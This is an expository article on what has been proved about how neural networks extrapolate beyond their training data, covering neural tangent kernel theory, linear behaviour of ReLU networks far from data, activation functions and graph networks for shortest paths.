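# How Neural Networks Extrapolate Beyond Their Training Data: What Has Been Proved, and What It Implies for Learned Goals

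## What is extrapolation, and why does training data leave it open?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs with their labels. This is usually done by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network computes an output for any input of the right format, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. Extrapolation is prediction on such inputs.

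How a network extrapolates matters whenever it is used in conditions that differ from its training. This is a particular concern for networks that compute a reward or a value, a number that steers another system's behaviour, because they assign a number to every situation, including those their designers never considered. Researchers have proved a fair amount about what networks compute beyond their training data, though usually under strong assumptions.

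### Leaving the training support

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, supply the definitions that most of the theory needs. Training examples come from some probability distribution, and the training support D is the set of inputs which that distribution can produce. Extrapolation is prediction on inputs outside D. To measure how well a trained model f does there, one needs the true function g, a loss ℓ that scores the gap between two outputs, and a distribution P over inputs outside D. The extrapolation error is then the average loss

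E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from P.

So a model's extrapolation error depends on P. It may be small just past the edge of the data and large further out. The error also depends on the values of g outside D, which the training examples don't include.

Some inputs lie outside the support because they are far from the training examples, as when a model trained on outdoor temperatures between −10 and 35 degrees receives a reading of 400. Others combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Xu and colleagues mention an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A picture of a camel in a meadow then lies outside the support, even if the collection contains many meadows and the picture's pixel values are no more extreme than those of any other.

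The remaining case is semantic shift, a change in what a situation means or in which features go together, while each number in the input stays within its usual range. For example, a mail filter that has learned to treat invoices from unknown senders as fraud might be installed in a wholesaler's accounts department, where such invoices are routine. Whether the input is then outside the training support depends on how much of the situation it records. If the message headers show the new department, the input is a combination that never appeared in training. If they don't, the filter receives much the same input as before but the right answer has changed, and no theorem about a function from inputs to outputs can distinguish the two situations.

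Another common definition is geometric. The convex hull of a data set is the set of all weighted averages of its points; in two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a prediction as extrapolation whenever the input lies outside the hull of the training data, and argue that in more than about 100 dimensions this is true of practically every new input. They rely partly on Bárány and Füredi's 1988 theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. At d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points. Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a pretrained network to convert pictures from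 ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into numbers. With 10 of those numbers per picture, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. With 30 numbers, 1% did.

The hull depends on a finite sample, though, while the support depends on the distribution. A test photograph from the same source as the training photographs lies inside the support by definition, but almost always outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) attributes this to the way volume concentrates near the boundary of a high-dimensional region, so that each new sample tends to fall outside the hull of the earlier ones. A point can also lie inside the hull but outside the support. An equal blend of two training photographs is in the hull, but a camera would hardly ever produce it. Balestriero and colleagues reasonably conclude that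 being outside the hull does not predict poor performance. Distance from the hull may matter more. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, lie outside the training hull but much nearer to it than images with randomly shuffled pixels do. The support is the more useful boundary for determining what the training examples leave undecided.

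### A sine curve and its double

Suppose the training inputs cover the interval from −π to π and the outputs follow sin(x). Now consider the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880,

which is the Taylor series of the sine cut off at degree 9. On the interval it stays within about 0.007 of the sine. At 2π, where the sine is 0, the polynomial equals about 11.9, and at 3π it has reached roughly 796.

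Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use this pair to calculate how well data from a training window can distinguish two functions. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two functions on the window, n the number of examples and σ the standard deviation of the noise in the outputs. They prove that, for at least one of the two functions, any test using data from the window has at most a Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)) chance of identifying it correctly when it is the true one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, with evenly spread inputs, ε is about 0.00145. With 1,000 examples and σ = 0.1, the limit is 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Cross-validation, the routine practice of checking a model on examples held back from training, has the same limit because those examples come from the same window.

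A million examples at the same noise level would almost surely separate this particular pair, and without noise a handful would be enough. But more data from the window cannot solve the general problem. A function that equals the sine up to π and then continues as the straight line −(x − π) matches the sine exactly on the window, so no number of examples from there can distinguish the two. Anyone who rejects that function is relying on a prior belief that the rule does not change at π.

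A trained network has some value at 2π all the same. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on values of the sine between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. Its average error, as a percentage of the average size of the true values, was 0.3% on the window and 155.9% beyond. They then trained the same design on values of the polynomial. Beyond the window that network missed the sine by 154.3%, practically the same figure, and both networks missed the polynomial by about 100%. Which function had produced the data made hardly any difference to the continuation. The continuation came from the network and its training. (Feeding in sin x and cos x in place of x cut the error to 0.3%, but whoever does this has already told the network that the function is periodic.)

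### One example, worked through

Implicit bias is the preference of a training procedure for some of the functions that fit the data over others. A very small network is enough to show it. A ReLU network consists of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, so the network as a whole is a piecewise-linear function: flat or sloping pieces that meet at bends. Let the input be a single number x, and let the network have one hidden layer of m units without constant terms:

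f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx).

All the aⱼ and wⱼ start as random draws from the standard normal distribution. The only training example has input x = 1 and target output 2. What does the trained network output at x = 3 and at x = −3?

Before training, f(x) is a sum of many small random terms, so its distribution approaches a normal one as m grows. The random function approaches a Gaussian process (GP), a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Neal described this limit for one hidden layer in 1996, and *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) includes a proof for networks of any depth. Its covariance function fully specifies the limit. In the small network, the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) is xx′/2 when x and x′ have the same sign. When they have opposite signs it is 0, because each hidden unit outputs zero for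 one of the two inputs.

A second function of two inputs controls what training does. Gradient descent on the squared error, in steps so small that time becomes continuous, changes the output at any input x at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Here K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. It measures how much a change of weights that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x. Correcting an error at a training input x′ therefore changes the output at any other input x, however distant, in proportion to K(x, x′). In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, K does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant throughout training. This limit is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For the small network, the NTK is xx′ when x and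 x′ have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ. Half of the xx′ comes from training the aⱼ and half from training the wⱼ.

With K fixed, the equation has an explicit solution. If the output starts at zero everywhere, training ends at

f(x) = (K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ)) · H⁻¹ · y,

where y lists the training outputs and H is the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs. Statisticians call this kernel regression: the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs, with weights that make the sum hit every training output. In the small network H is the single number 1, so f(x) = 2·K(x, 1). That gives f(3) = 6 and f(−3) = 0.

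The prediction at −3 is 0 because training corrects only the units that respond to the input 1. Those units have positive w, so they output zero at −3. Any function that equals 2x for positive x and cx for negative x fits the example, whatever the value of c, and training arrives at c = 0. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, among all functions that fit the data, kernel regression with the NTK returns the one whose coefficients on the kernel's fixed list of features have the smallest sum of squares.

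### What the kernel regime assumes

The formula describes a trained network only in the kernel regime, also known as lazy training. The network must be infinitely wide, its weights must start at random with a particular scaling, and gradient descent must take infinitesimal steps. The version above also needs the squared loss. Under these conditions the weights barely move, so the network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights, an equivalent description that *Neural Tangents* (2019) summarises. Its internal features stay as they were at the random start. When training changes the features substantially, the network is in the feature-learning regime, where the formula is not guaranteed to hold.

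*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to finite width and to ReLU units, which the smoothness assumptions of Jacot and colleagues strictly exclude. If the network is wide enough (the bound is a polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and a few other quantities) and its output starts close to zero, then its prediction at a test input of length 1 is within ε of kernel regression with high probability. The restriction to length 1 matters for extrapolation because these networks have no constant terms. Making an input R times as long multiplies both predictions by R, so the permitted gap becomes Rε. The gap can therefore grow large far from the data, though it stays the same relative to the size of the predictions.

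The proof also requires H to have an inverse, which depends on the data. If the small network is also trained on an example at x = 2, H has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and therefore no inverse. The network can fit only the value 4 there, because f(2) is always twice f(1). Adding constant terms to the units would remove this particular obstacle.

Networks of ordinary size seem to do more than this. Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel for image-processing networks, and their best kernel classified 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Finite networks of the same designs did 5 to 6 percentage points better, so they concluded that theory within the kernel regime probably cannot explain all of neural networks' success.

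*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) verifies one part of the theory in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only when every step follows formally. The theorem covers two-layer networks with smooth, bounded units, fixed constant terms and squared loss, and Zhu applies it to tanh units. If such a network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ gradient descent in continuous time follows exactly one path, and the summed squared error along that path is at most ‖y‖²·e^(−λ₀t/2) at time t. The constant λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix averaged over random initial weights. Zhu assumes that λ₀ is positive and does not prove this in Lean for any specific way of drawing the initial weights. The theorem does not cover ReLU units or deeper networks. For 16 or 32 training examples, its width conditions require between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ units,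 which Zhu acknowledges is far more than any network in use has.

The theorem bounds the network's error only at the training inputs, so it does not determine the network's output anywhere else. Lean has also checked a lemma that could extend the argument to new inputs by bounding the gap between the network and its Taylor expansion, but Zhu has not yet connected the lemma's hypotheses to the main theorem. The lemma's bound also loosens with roughly the square of the input's length, so it is weakest for inputs far from the origin.

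### Four kinds of theorem

Claims about extrapolation rest on quite different grounds, and the network with one example is small enough to show them side by side.

Some theorems follow from the architecture and hold for every setting of the weights. A ReLU network without constant terms satisfies f(3) = 3·f(1), so any such network that fits the example gives 6 at x = 3. A ReLU network with constant terms has finitely many linear pieces, so it eventually becomes straight along any ray from the origin, but the architecture does not determine where the last bend is or what the slope is after it.

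The training example does not determine the value f(−3) = 0, because other weights fit it equally well and give a different value at −3. That value comes from a theorem about where a training procedure ends up, and it holds only under that procedure's conditions. For instance, if the output did not start at zero, the left half of the function would keep its random starting values. The best-known result of this type, by Xu and colleagues, is that wide two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime approach linear functions at a rate of 1/t as the distance t from the origin grows.

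We can also ignore the path of training and choose the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the data. This network is called the minimum-norm interpolant, where an interpolant is any function that fits every training point exactly. In the small network, units with negative w add to the sum and contribute nothing to the fit, so the minimum-norm interpolant doesn't use them, and f(−3) is again 0. In larger problems, training and norm minimization can give different answers, so showing that training finds the smallest weights takes a separate argument.

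The results so far don't show whether 0 is the correct output at −3. The correct output is −6 if the true function is 2x and 6 if it is 2|x|. A proof of correctness has to assume something about the true function, such as that it is linear, periodic, or additive (a sum of terms that each depend on one feature or one group of features). The training data must also single out one function among those the assumption allows. If the true function is linear, the small network needs just one more example, at x = −1 with output −2, and the kernel formula then returns 2x everywhere.

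## What does a ReLU network do far from its data?

The small network that fitted one example was straight on each side of zero because its units had no constant terms. Ordinary ReLU networks have constant terms, called biases, and bend in many places. But far enough from zero in any direction, every ReLU network of finite size becomes straight, whatever its weights.

At a given input, each hidden unit is either on, passing on its weighted sum, or off, outputting zero. If we fix which units are on, the whole network is one affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The inputs that share an on-off pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per unit, so they form a convex region. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, and so at most that many regions. A ray from the origin consists of the points tv, where v is a direction (a vector of length 1) and t is the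 distance from the origin. The ray can't re-enter a convex region that it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance it stays in one region. There, the network's output is f(tv) = α + βt for some constants α and β.

With one hidden layer we can write the details down. If

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

then unit j bends the function on the ray at t = −bⱼ/(wⱼ·v), provided this is positive. The final slope β is the sum of aⱼ(wⱼ·v) over the units with wⱼ·v > 0, since those are the units that are on far out.

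The architecture doesn't determine where the last bend is or what value β has. If a network fits x² well on training data between −3 and 3, adding the unit 50·max(0, x − 1000) leaves its training outputs unchanged but makes the function turn sharply upward at x = 1000. Adding 50·max(0, x − 3.1) instead makes it turn just past the data. A large enough network could also follow a sine wave closely for any finite distance before its straight part begins.

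A unit whose bend lies beyond all the training inputs is either zero or exactly affine on the data, so the bend has no effect on the training error, and nothing in training pushes it to any particular place. Bends within the data do affect the error. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² between −3 and 3 with ReLU networks that could have up to twelve bends. Going from 5 evenly spaced training points to 150 increased the number of bends used only from 10 to 12 but reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends were better placed.

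### The linear extrapolation theorem

In an infinitely wide network there is no finite number of regions to count, so the argument above gives nothing. Xu and colleagues proved a separate result for this case, and they stress that it does not follow from the finite number of regions. It covers a two-layer ReLU network (one hidden layer and an output layer) trained with squared loss in the kernel regime. For every direction v there is a number β_v such that, as t grows,

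f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v·h for every h > 0.

The theorem also bounds how quickly the slope approaches β_v. The average slope between t and t + h is within ε of β_v once t exceeds a constant times 1/ε. Both β_v and the constant depend on the training data and the direction.

The proof needs the neural tangent kernel for inputs with several coordinates. The network is the earlier one with m hidden units and no biases, except that x and each wⱼ are now vectors. The gradient of f(x) with respect to aⱼ is max(0, wⱼ·x)/√m. With respect to wⱼ it is aⱼx/√m if the unit is on and zero if it is off. Multiplying the gradients at two inputs x and x′, adding over all units and letting m grow gives

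K(x, x′) = E[max(0, w·x)·max(0, w·x′)] + (x·x′)·P(w·x > 0 and w·x′ > 0),

where w is a random normal vector. Both terms depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle θ between them, and working out the averages gives

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖·[sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ]/(2π).

In one dimension θ is either 0 or π, and the kernel reduces to that of the small network. For two inputs of length 1, the kernel is 1 when they coincide, 0.47 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0.16 when they are at a right angle and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

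The trained network's prediction is f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ), where the coefficients cᵢ are the entries of H⁻¹y. Going from v to tv multiplies the length of the input by t and leaves its angle to every training input unchanged. So K(tv, xᵢ) = t·K(v, xᵢ), and therefore

f(tv) = t·f(v).

Without biases, then, the prediction is a straight line along every ray right from the origin, and the theorem is trivial.

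To include biases, append the number 1 to every input, writing [x|1] for the longer vector. Each unit's extra weight multiplies this 1 and serves as its bias. The appended 1 doesn't grow with t, so [tv|1] changes direction as well as length. It turns towards [v|0], and the angle that remains between them is arctan(1/t). The kernel still scales with the length of the whole vector, so we can take out a factor of t:

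f(tv) = t·F(1/t), where F(s) = Σᵢ cᵢK([v|s], [xᵢ|1]).

No training input points exactly along [v|0] or exactly against it, because its last entry is 1. The kernel is smooth in that case, so F has a Taylor expansion around s = 0, and

f(tv) = F(0)·t + F′(0) + F″(0)/(2t) + …

The limiting slope β_v is F(0). The second term is a constant, which shifts the line up or down. The remaining terms bend the function. The largest of them shrinks like 1/t, so the gap between the function and its limiting line does too. The error in the slope between t and t + h is roughly |F″(0)|/(2t(t + h)), which shrinks like 1/t² once t is large. The theorem's 1/t bound on the slope error is therefore correct but not tight.

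We can check this on the single training example from before, x = 1 with output 2, now for a network with biases. For x ≥ 1 the formula gives

f(x) = [x − 1 + (x + 1)(3π/2 + 2 arctan(1/x))]/(2π),

and the line it approaches is 0.909·(x + 1).

| x | Prediction | Final line | Gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.818 | 0.182 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 3.728 | 3.637 | 0.091 | 0.884 |
| 10 | 10.031 | 10.001 | 0.031 | 0.906 |
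| 100 | 91.828 | 91.825 | 0.003 | 0.909 |

Adding biases changed the prediction at x = 3 considerably from its earlier value of 6, though both functions are straight far from the data. On the negative side, where there are no data, the slope with biases tends to about 0.091 instead of 0.

The constant F″(0) contains the coefficients cᵢ, which can be very large when two nearby training inputs have very different outputs. The theorem therefore gives a rate but no absolute distance. It also assumes that the network's output is zero before training. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) gives the formula without this assumption, for networks without biases. The trained output is then the random starting function f₀ plus a kernel regression on the errors that f₀ makes at the training inputs. Since f₀ also scales with distance along each ray, it adds a random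 amount to the slope in each direction, and this amount does not shrink with distance.

### Where the bends are

Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by examining which hidden units still switch on or off far out. A unit with weights w and bias b bends at t = −b/(w·v), and at the start of training both b and w·v are drawn from the standard normal distribution. The share of all units that bend on the ray beyond distance t is therefore arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. In the kernel regime the weights barely move, so these shares stay the same through training. Knowing how the network is trained gives an estimate of the distance by which most of the bending is over, which the counting argument could not give.

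The distance in this calculation is measured from the origin, not from the data, on a scale set by the biases. Suppose all the training inputs lie within 0.01 of the origin. At t = 0.5, at least fifty times as far out as any of them, about 70% of the bends on the ray are still ahead, so the network's function can keep curving far past its data before it becomes linear. Practitioners usually rescale their inputs to a size of about 1, which puts most of the bends in or near the range of the data, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

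### How soon real networks become straight

The theorem doesn't cover networks of ordinary size, so Xu and colleagues tested them experimentally. They trained networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, varying the learning rate, the batch size and how the initial weights were drawn. The training inputs had one, two or eight coordinates and either filled a cube extending to 0.5 or 1 in each coordinate or lay on a sphere of radius 0.5 or 1. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they picked 5,000 random directions. Along each one, they fitted a straight line to 100 predictions, starting where the ray left the region covered by the training data and continuing for ten times the range of the data.

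They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the predictions that a straight line accounts for. According to the main text, R² was always above 0.99, but the appendix is more careful and reports this for over 96% of the results. Either way, the predictions were close to straight almost from the edge of the data.

R² is a lenient measure of linearity, however. Over the same stretch, from the edge of the data at distance r out to 11r, a straight line fits x² with an R² of about 0.96 and the square root of x with about 0.98. A value above 0.99 therefore rules out curves as strong as these, but not milder ones. The theorem predicts mild curvature near the data, as the table shows.

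The same experiments tested which functions the networks could extrapolate correctly. The theorem implies that, far from its data, a ReLU network can only match functions that are close to linear along rays from the origin. The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines cos(2πxᵢ), and sums of square roots, with test inputs reaching out to 2, 5 or 10. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. This function isn't linear overall, but it is linear along each ray, with a slope that depends on the ray's direction. Linear functions were the easiest to extrapolate, provided the training inputs covered enough directions.

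Some of these failures could be predicted without an experiment. Along any straight line, a ReLU network of finite size is linear past its last bend, so a quadratic function eventually outgrows it. Xu and colleagues also found that the failure begins almost at the edge of the data, even in networks with more layers and larger training steps than the theorem allows.

### Far from the data but near the origin

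An input can be far from all the training data and still be close to the origin. If the training inputs are temperatures in kelvin, they might all lie between 263 and 308, and an input near 0 would be far outside that range. The theorem is about large t, so it doesn't apply to such an input. The kernel depends on lengths and angles measured from the origin, so rotating all the inputs together leaves the predictions unchanged, but shifting them changes the predictions.

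*A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) considers a training set shifted infinitely far away in one direction while the test input stays near the origin. Kim proves that a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime then becomes a quadratic function near the origin.

The kernel formula lets us check this directly in one dimension. If a single training example moves off to the right, the prediction at x becomes proportional to

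1 + πx + 2x·arctan(x).

Near zero this is 1 + πx + 2x² − (2/3)x⁴ + …, so the function looks like a quadratic close to the origin. But its fourth derivative there is −16, which contradicts the theorem as stated. The part of the function beyond 1 + πx is 1.57 at x = 1, where 2x² would give 2, and 7.5 at x = 3, where 2x² would give 18. Further out, the function approaches a straight line on the right, as Xu and colleagues' theorem requires, and levels off on the left.

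The error seems to come from a step in the proof that differentiates an average over the random bias weights. Kim differentiates the coefficients in this average but leaves out the bias weights' normal density, which also has non-zero derivatives at zero. A weaker but still useful claim holds. The prediction is curved between the origin and the region where the straight-line behaviour takes over, even when there are no data nearby. The bends of the hidden units cluster around the origin wherever the training data are.

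### Deeper networks

Xu and colleagues proved their theorem for two layers and suggest that the technique may extend to more. The extension is simple for networks without biases. St-Arnaud and colleagues, building on earlier work by Jacot and colleagues and by Arora and colleagues, give the ReLU kernel for any number of layers. At every depth, the kernel is proportional to the length of each input, so f(tv) = t·f(v). The argument with F(1/t) also carries over if the only bias is the 1 appended to the input, because the deeper kernel is still a smooth function of the angle as long as the two inputs are not parallel. Biases in later layers break the exact scaling, and the argument would need more work to cover them.

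Depth does change the slopes. Each layer maps the correlation between two inputs to a higher one, unless the inputs are already parallel. Two inputs at a right angle begin with correlation 0, which becomes 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a very deep network, every pair of inputs looks nearly the same. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that if we scale the kernel to equal 1 for an input paired with itself, its value for any two different inputs of length 1 tends to 1/4 as the number of layers L grows, at a rate of 1/L.

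The effect on extrapolation follows from the regression formula. If every kernel value between different inputs is exactly 1/4, the prediction at any new input of length 1 is

f(v) = (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 3),

where the yᵢ are the training outputs and n is their number. With many examples this is practically the average training output. Along every ray that doesn't pass through a training input, the network then has the same slope. It is still straight far from its data, but the slope contains no information about which direction the input lies in.

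St-Arnaud and colleagues propose to avoid this by stopping training early and limiting the depth, with deeper networks permitted when training inputs are closer together. They show that predictions can then still vary from one new input to another. Their bounds on the size of the predictions grow in proportion to the number of examples, so they are weak for large data sets. Their analysis also assumes that the layers are far wider than the network is deep, so it covers only one way of making a network deep.

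### Other activation functions

An activation function is the function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum z, and max(0, z) is one choice. A network's behaviour far from its data depends mostly on what the activation does for very large positive and negative z. Tanh and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), level off on both sides. Along any ray, each unit of a one-hidden-layer network with such an activation tends to a constant, so the network's output does too.

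The constant can be far from the last training output. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on x² between −3 and 3, where the output at both ends is 9, and evaluated them from −6 to 6. The sigmoid network rose past 9 and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Its output kept changing for a while beyond the data because the units reach their limits one after another as x grows. The ReLU network continued in a straight line. If its slope at the edge matches that of x² at x = 3, the line is 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36.

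Xu and colleagues also trained networks with tanh, cosine and quadratic activations, each on several target functions. The networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target. A tanh network extrapolated a tanh function correctly, but not the other targets, and it needed training data wide enough to include the function's flat parts. Cosine networks were so hard to train that the researchers restricted the cosine targets to one or two input coordinates and left out the networks that failed to fit their training data.

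The quadratic activation z² shows how much the match depends on the whole architecture. A two-layer network with this activation is a polynomial of degree 2, whatever its weights, and it extrapolated quadratic targets well from training inputs between −1 and 1 to test inputs between −5 and 5. A four-layer network applies the squaring three times, so it is a polynomial of degree up to 8. It can fit the training data just as closely, but any small leftover higher-degree term grows quickly outside the training range. For example, an eighth-power term with a coefficient of 0.0001 adds at most 0.0001 to the output between −1 and 1, but 39 at x = 5. The four-layer networks did not extrapolate well, even though they can represent the target exactly.

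The GELU activation, zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, is common in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A single GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive z and nearly zero for large negative z. A whole GELU network need not grow without limit on one side of its data and flatten out on the other, because its units can have input weights of opposite sign.

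This is wrong, because the network contains units that face in both directions. A unit with a positive input weight grows as x increases and fades to zero as x decreases, and a unit with a negative input weight does the reverse. Adding one of each gives

xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x·erf(x/√2),

where erf is the error function, which tends to 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The sum grows like |x| on both sides, although neither unit does. The same mistake would be possible with ReLU units, since max(0, z) is also flat on one side. In fact the two activations are nearly identical for large z, and they already differ by only 0.004 at z = 3 and z = −3. Once all of its units are well past their bends, a GELU network with one hidden layer is therefore almost exactly straight.

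Rocha and colleagues confirmed this in a GELU network trained on x². Of its 64 hidden units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's slope was 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left. Its output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while x² is 40,000 at both points. They then trained 15 GELU networks with between 4 and 128 units, and 14 of them diverged on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights after training, and its output levelled off on the left. It also fitted its data worst among the networks of its width.

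Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, so a test over a short range would have made it look the best at extrapolating. These measurements all used one target function and networks with a single hidden layer. Rocha and colleagues restrict the claim of divergence to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalization between their layers. They also cite experiments in which networks with many input coordinates tended towards a constant output instead.

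## When does a wide network extrapolate correctly?

A ReLU network becomes linear far from its training data, so linear functions are the natural ones for it to extrapolate correctly, but it still has to learn the right slopes. Xu and colleagues prove when it learns them for a linear target β·x, where β is a fixed vector of coefficients.

The small one-dimensional network without biases can go either way. If the true function is y = x and the only training example is (1, 1), the network learns max(x, 0) and answers 0 at x = −5. If we add the example (−1, −1), the prediction is

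f(x) = K(x, 1) − K(x, −1).

This equals x everywhere. Linear regression without an intercept needs only one example, while the ReLU network needs one on each side of zero.

### Training data in every direction

Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues extends this to inputs with d coordinates. If the training inputs include d mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites (2d examples in all), a two-layer network in the kernel regime learns the linear target β·x exactly, for every x.

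They prove it with Lagrange multipliers, but the kernel formula gives a shorter route. Reversing x′ changes the angle θ to π − θ, and the formula then gives

K(x, x′) − K(x, −x′) = x·x′.

Suppose the i-th vector xᵢ gets coefficient cᵢ and its opposite gets −cᵢ. The weighted sum of kernel values is then x·(Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ). The vectors span the whole space, so we can choose the cᵢ to make Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ equal to β. The resulting function, β·x, fits every training output. No other weighted sum of kernel values does, so kernel regression returns β·x. The vectors must be linearly independent but need not be perpendicular. Xu and colleagues ran the kernel regression on 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

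Real datasets don't consist of exact opposite pairs, so Theorem 2 instead requires the training support to contain a connected set that meets every direction. This means that for any non-zero vector w, some positive multiple of w is in the set. A cube or a sphere around the origin qualifies. As the number of examples grows, the prediction at every x then converges in probability to β·x.

The published proof shows that a large sample almost surely comes close to containing the examples that Lemma 1 needs, and concludes that the predictions come close too. It doesn't fully justify that last step, because H grows with the sample and can become nearly singular. The conclusion still holds, because the target is linear and so belongs to the space of functions that the kernel can build. Without noise, kernel regression on an ever denser sample converges to a function in that space that agrees with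 the target on the support. Every function in the space satisfies f(tv) = t·f(v) for t > 0, so its values at one point in each direction determine it everywhere. The support includes a point in every direction, so the limit must be the target.

Xu and colleagues trained networks of ordinary size on inputs extending to 5 or 10 and tested them on inputs extending to 20 or 50. The error was small when the training inputs covered all directions, but much larger when one coordinate was fixed at 0.1 or some coordinates had only one sign. They suggest that misleading correlations, such as camels appearing only in deserts, hurt extrapolation by leaving some directions out of the training data.

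Both proofs use the kernel without biases, and biases change the result. Adding biases appends a 1 to every input, so the training inputs cannot cover every direction of the longer space. If we repeat the calculation for the examples (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with biases, the prediction at x = 5 is 3.45, and the slope far from the data tends to 0.595 instead of 1. Filling the whole interval from −1 to 1 with examples of y = x raises that slope only to 0.604, while moving the two examples out to x = 10 and x = −10 raises it to 0.961. So a network with biases in the kernel regime recovers a linear function only approximately, and the approximation is good only when the data extend far from the origin relative to the scale of the biases. The training ranges of 5 and 10 may have helped in the experiments.

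### Putting the non-linearity into the architecture

Few interesting functions are linear, but many algorithms consist of linear steps joined by a simple non-linear operation, such as taking a minimum. Xu and colleagues propose that a network extrapolates well if its designers build the non-linear operations into the architecture or the input features, so that the learned parts only have to be linear. They call this linear algorithmic alignment. They hypothesize that the network can then learn the target to any required accuracy from some limited training set, including on inputs outside that set's range. They prove this in one simplified case.

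The main examples are graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A graph neural network keeps a vector for every node and updates these vectors in rounds. In each round, a small feedforward network takes a node's vector, a neighbour's vector and the weight of the edge between them. The sum of its outputs over all neighbours becomes the node's new vector.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths works in similar rounds:

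dₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)].

Here w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u, and dₖ(u) is the length of the shortest route to u with at most k steps. If the graph network takes a minimum over neighbours, its feedforward part only has to learn d + w, which is linear. If it takes a sum, its feedforward parts must learn non-linear functions that reproduce the minimum. They could use exponentials, since −log(e^(−a) + e^(−b)) is roughly the smaller of a and b when the two are far apart, but a ReLU network cannot extrapolate an exponential beyond its training data.

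Xu and colleagues trained on graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths between 1 and 5, then tested on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths up to 10. Networks that take the minimum had lower errors than networks that sum, though they report the errors only as plots. Error was highest after training on very sparse or very dense graphs. The shortest paths had at most three steps in both training and testing. A network that had learned 1.001·d + w instead of d + w would do well on this test, but its error would compound over a route of a hundred steps, since 1.001¹⁰⁰ is about 1.1.

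Theorem 3 concerns learning the largest degree in a graph, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours. The network sums over neighbours and then takes the maximum over all nodes. If every node has the same input feature, a hidden unit with positive weight computes a multiple of the largest degree D, and one with negative weight computes a multiple of the smallest degree δ. In the kernel regime, the learned function is then a weighted sum of four quantities: D, δ, D times the number of nodes with degree D, and δ times the number with degree δ. If the training graphs' lists of these four numbers span four dimensions, the network learns D exactly. Training graphs that are all cycles fail this condition because every node has degree 2, so D and δ are always equal and training cannot separate them.

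The experiments mostly fit the condition. Networks were trained on graphs with 20 to 30 nodes and tested on graphs with 50 to 100. Errors were higher after training on cycles, ladders or graphs whose nodes all had degree 4, and lower after training on trees or varied random graphs. Networks trained on complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other, also did well. Xu and colleagues count this as agreement, but complete graphs fail the condition too, since D equals δ in each of them. Kernel regression trained on complete graphs would return the average of D and δ.

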